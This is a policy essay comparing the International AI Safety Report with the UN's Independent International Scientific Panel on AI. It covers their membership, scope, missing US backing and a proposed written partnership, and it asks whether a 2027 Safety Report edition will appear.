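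Some of the facts changed in the five months between the reports. In February, Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. By July the Panel's figure was over a billion. The Panel could also discuss the decades-old software flaws that AI models found that spring, after the Safety Report was published. But Bengio's team might have covered these developments just as well in a Key Update of a few pages, so they alone would not have justified a second body, with 40 experts.

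The argument about scarce expertise applies to Bengio, who leads both projects, but it is weaker for almost everyone else. The other 36 members do not appear to have had a role in the 2026 Safety Report. Many of them work on farming, health care, languages or children's rights, and their expertise would have been of little use in a report on frontier risks. In that sense, the Panel brought new people into this kind of work instead of competing with the Safety Report for the same experts.

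Officials' reading time may be the scarcer resource. The two reports come to almost 200 pages without their references. A ministry with two people working on AI will read the summaries at best, and has no quick way to tell which report to trust on which subject.

### What the Panel adds

According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 of the UN's 193 member states nominated advisers for the 2026 edition of the Safety Report. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among them. The writers are even less widely spread. Apart from Concordia AI in Beijing, their institutions appear to be almost entirely in Europe and North America.

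Of the 37 countries with nationals on the Panel, 17 are not on the Safety Report's list of nominating countries. Five of these are members of the European Union, which nominates its own adviser, and one is the United States. The other 11 include Russia, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa and Ethiopia.

A wider mandate makes a finding harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few rich countries, which matters if governments are to agree on common rules, though it doesn't make the finding any truer. An official in Islamabad, for example, can read a text that a Pakistani physician helped write and that the Assembly requested without a vote.

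The Panel also gives governments something to do besides guarding against harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose AI is already useful in health care, science and education, but they explicitly focus on risks.

A study in the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows why the wider scope is useful. Researchers in Türkiye ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students learning mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, and students with a tutoring system that gave hints and led them through the steps did 127% better. When the researchers later tested what the students had learned, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected, apparently because they had let it do the thinking. The tutoring system greatly reduced this problem.

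An education minister needs both parts of that result. A report on risks would naturally include the lost learning but might well leave out the better tutor, which the minister could buy. The Panel has similar material on farming. In 12 countries, early warnings triggered aid before a crisis, and evidence suggests that families ate more varied diets and skipped fewer meals as a result.

The Panel also has a guaranteed place on the agenda at the Global Dialogue and in the General Assembly, though delegates may not read its reports. Nobody is obliged to receive the Safety Report, which depends on the interest of whichever government hosts the next AI summit.

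### What the Safety Report does better

The Safety Report is the better source on the risks of the most advanced systems. It is three times as long and covers a narrower field, and well over a hundred people outside the writing team had a chance to find mistakes. Its chair can also settle disagreements about wording, while the Panel must find wording that 40 people will accept.

The Safety Report can also discuss more freely who is behind an attack. It reports that "malicious actors and state-associated groups" are using AI tools in cyber operations, citing security analyses by AI companies. The Panel writes about criminals and private actors because governments excluded military AI from its work. It does cite Anthropic's account of what the company called the first AI-orchestrated spying campaign, but only to support a sentence about the misuse of open models. The Safety Report is therefore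 more useful to a government that wants to know which of its neighbours might use AI against its power grid, but it still offers little help with that question.

### The idea of two tracks

Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues foresaw the problem in August 2024, a month before the Advisory Body's final report. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they argued that no single institution could do the whole job and proposed two tracks. The UN would lead one, producing periodic reports on a broad range of subjects with deep involvement by member states, much as the IPCC does. On the other, independent scientists would continue to write a yearly assessment of the risks of advanced AI, which could be quicker and more technical.

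The Safety Report has followed this plan closely, even more so since it narrowed its scope in 2026. The Panel has followed only half of the plan. Its subject is broad, but governments gave up the plenary through which they would have guided its work, and they want a report every year. The Panel is therefore a group of independent scientists who write quickly, which is what Pouget and Dennis wanted for the other track.

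That choice removed one of the natural differences between the two projects. A UN report that took four years and had every government's approval would be easy to tell apart from the Safety Report. Because both are yearly reports by independent scientists, they differ only in the subjects they cover, and so far only Bengio's team has given up any subjects.

### What the UN says about the other report

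The United Nations' FAQ addresses whether the Panel duplicates existing work by saying that it fills a gap "that no existing body currently addresses". That answer does not mention the Safety Report. Elsewhere in the FAQ, the UN promises not to duplicate national and regional efforts, but this does not cover the Safety Report, which is international.

The claim that the panel is the first global scientific body on AI is fair if "global" means that every UN member state had a vote on its creation. The Safety Report is also arguably not a "body", since it is written by a team that a government commissioned. On its website, the panel also calls its preliminary report a "first-of-its-kind independent scientific assessment" of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, which is hard to defend because Bengio's team had already published three independent scientific assessments of capabilities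 and risks. The panel's report was new in its attention to opportunities and its UN mandate.

The UN also contrasts the Panel's continuing work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The Safety Report is not a one-off, since it has produced five publications in 21 months. It might be time-limited, because the series depends on Britain's willingness to continue, but the Panel's future is also uncertain.

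The 2026 International AI Safety Report names the Panel twice and describes the two as complementary. The UN's FAQ does not mention the Safety Report, so readers who rely on the FAQ will not learn that a longer and better-reviewed report on AI's risks exists. Officials may have wanted to avoid advertising a rival, or to keep a British project out of a text for 193 governments.

### A partnership that nobody wrote down

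The Advisory Body recommended a partnership with the Safety Report. In the Global Digital Compact, governments loosened this to drawing on existing initiatives. Resolution 79/325 names no partner. It allows the Panel to consult outside experts informally, so members can talk to the Safety Report's writers but don't have to.

No formal agreement between the Panel and the Safety Report appears to have followed. The closest thing to one is the UN's seat on the Safety Report's advisory panel. According to the UK Government, Amandeep Gill, who now coordinates the Panel's secretariat, held that seat in July 2025. He may have given it up since, because the list of advisers changed before the 2026 edition. Australia, for instance, had not nominated anyone by July 2025, but Liming Zhu of its national science agency later became an adviser. The seat belongs to the UN Secretariat, and the Panel's scientists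 do not have one of their own.

Mila is another informal link, because some of its people worked on the Panel's report and others help run the Safety Report's secretariat. Such links work well while Bengio leads both projects, but they would probably stop working if he left either one.

A written agreement of a page or two would be enough. The Panel could agree to name the Safety Report as its starting point on frontier risks and add only what has changed or what matters especially to developing countries. That would free several pages, and many hours of unpaid work, for subjects that nobody else covers. In return, the Safety Report's senior advisers could review the Panel's technical sections. Such a review would have caught the citation from 2015. Some governments might object that the UN was handing part of its work to a British project. The Panel could answer by judging each finding for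 itself before adopting it and explaining where it disagreed.

### Why the United States is missing from the 2026 edition

The United States supported the report's first full edition in January 2025 through its Department of Commerce. Six months later, the department's Abby Warren was still on the British list of advisers. The United States is the only one of the 30 countries on that list that does not appear in the 2026 edition.

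Bengio has confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. They have not explained why, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for comment. The government's general retreat from international bodies is a more likely reason than an objection to the text. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, and nine days after the Safety Report came out, it voted against appointing the Panel's members.

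The absence of the United States has little practical effect on the Safety Report. Advisers never endorsed any policy, so losing one does not change what the text says. Nine of the 33 writers work at American universities, and the biggest American AI companies reviewed the draft. The political effect is larger, because the country that hosts most of the leading developers no longer backs either report. This weakens one possible argument for keeping both, that the Safety Report could keep the US government involved where the UN could not.

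### Whether there will be a 2027 edition

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a third full edition of the Safety Report. This is weak evidence that the series has ended, because every edition so far has come out shortly before a summit, and the next summit is not until June 2027. The Swiss communications office's notice *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, 2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June, so spring 2027 would be the natural time for a new edition.

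The summits have no permanent organisation behind them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that they still depend on an improvised secretariat and the host's preferred agenda, even though governments have announced hosts through 2028. It argues for a more durable secretariat, which would also give the Safety Report a more secure home than a series of British commissions. Bengio and two members of the Safety Report's secretariat are among the paper's authors.

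A spring edition of the Safety Report would clash with the Panel's first full report, which is due for the Global Dialogue on 3 May, about seven weeks before the Geneva summit. Bengio would have to finish both at almost the same time, and neither team could make much use of the other's text. Publishing the Safety Report in January or February, as in the past two years, would be better because the Panel could then rely on it for the newest evidence on risk. If the writers have not started by now, it is probably too late to do this in 2027.

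If Britain ends the series instead, the Panel's reports will become the main international assessment of AI's risks by default. The Panel would then need to write far more than a few paragraphs on loss of control, and it has no paid writers. The British government could help by announcing its plans before the Panel settles the outline of its May report.
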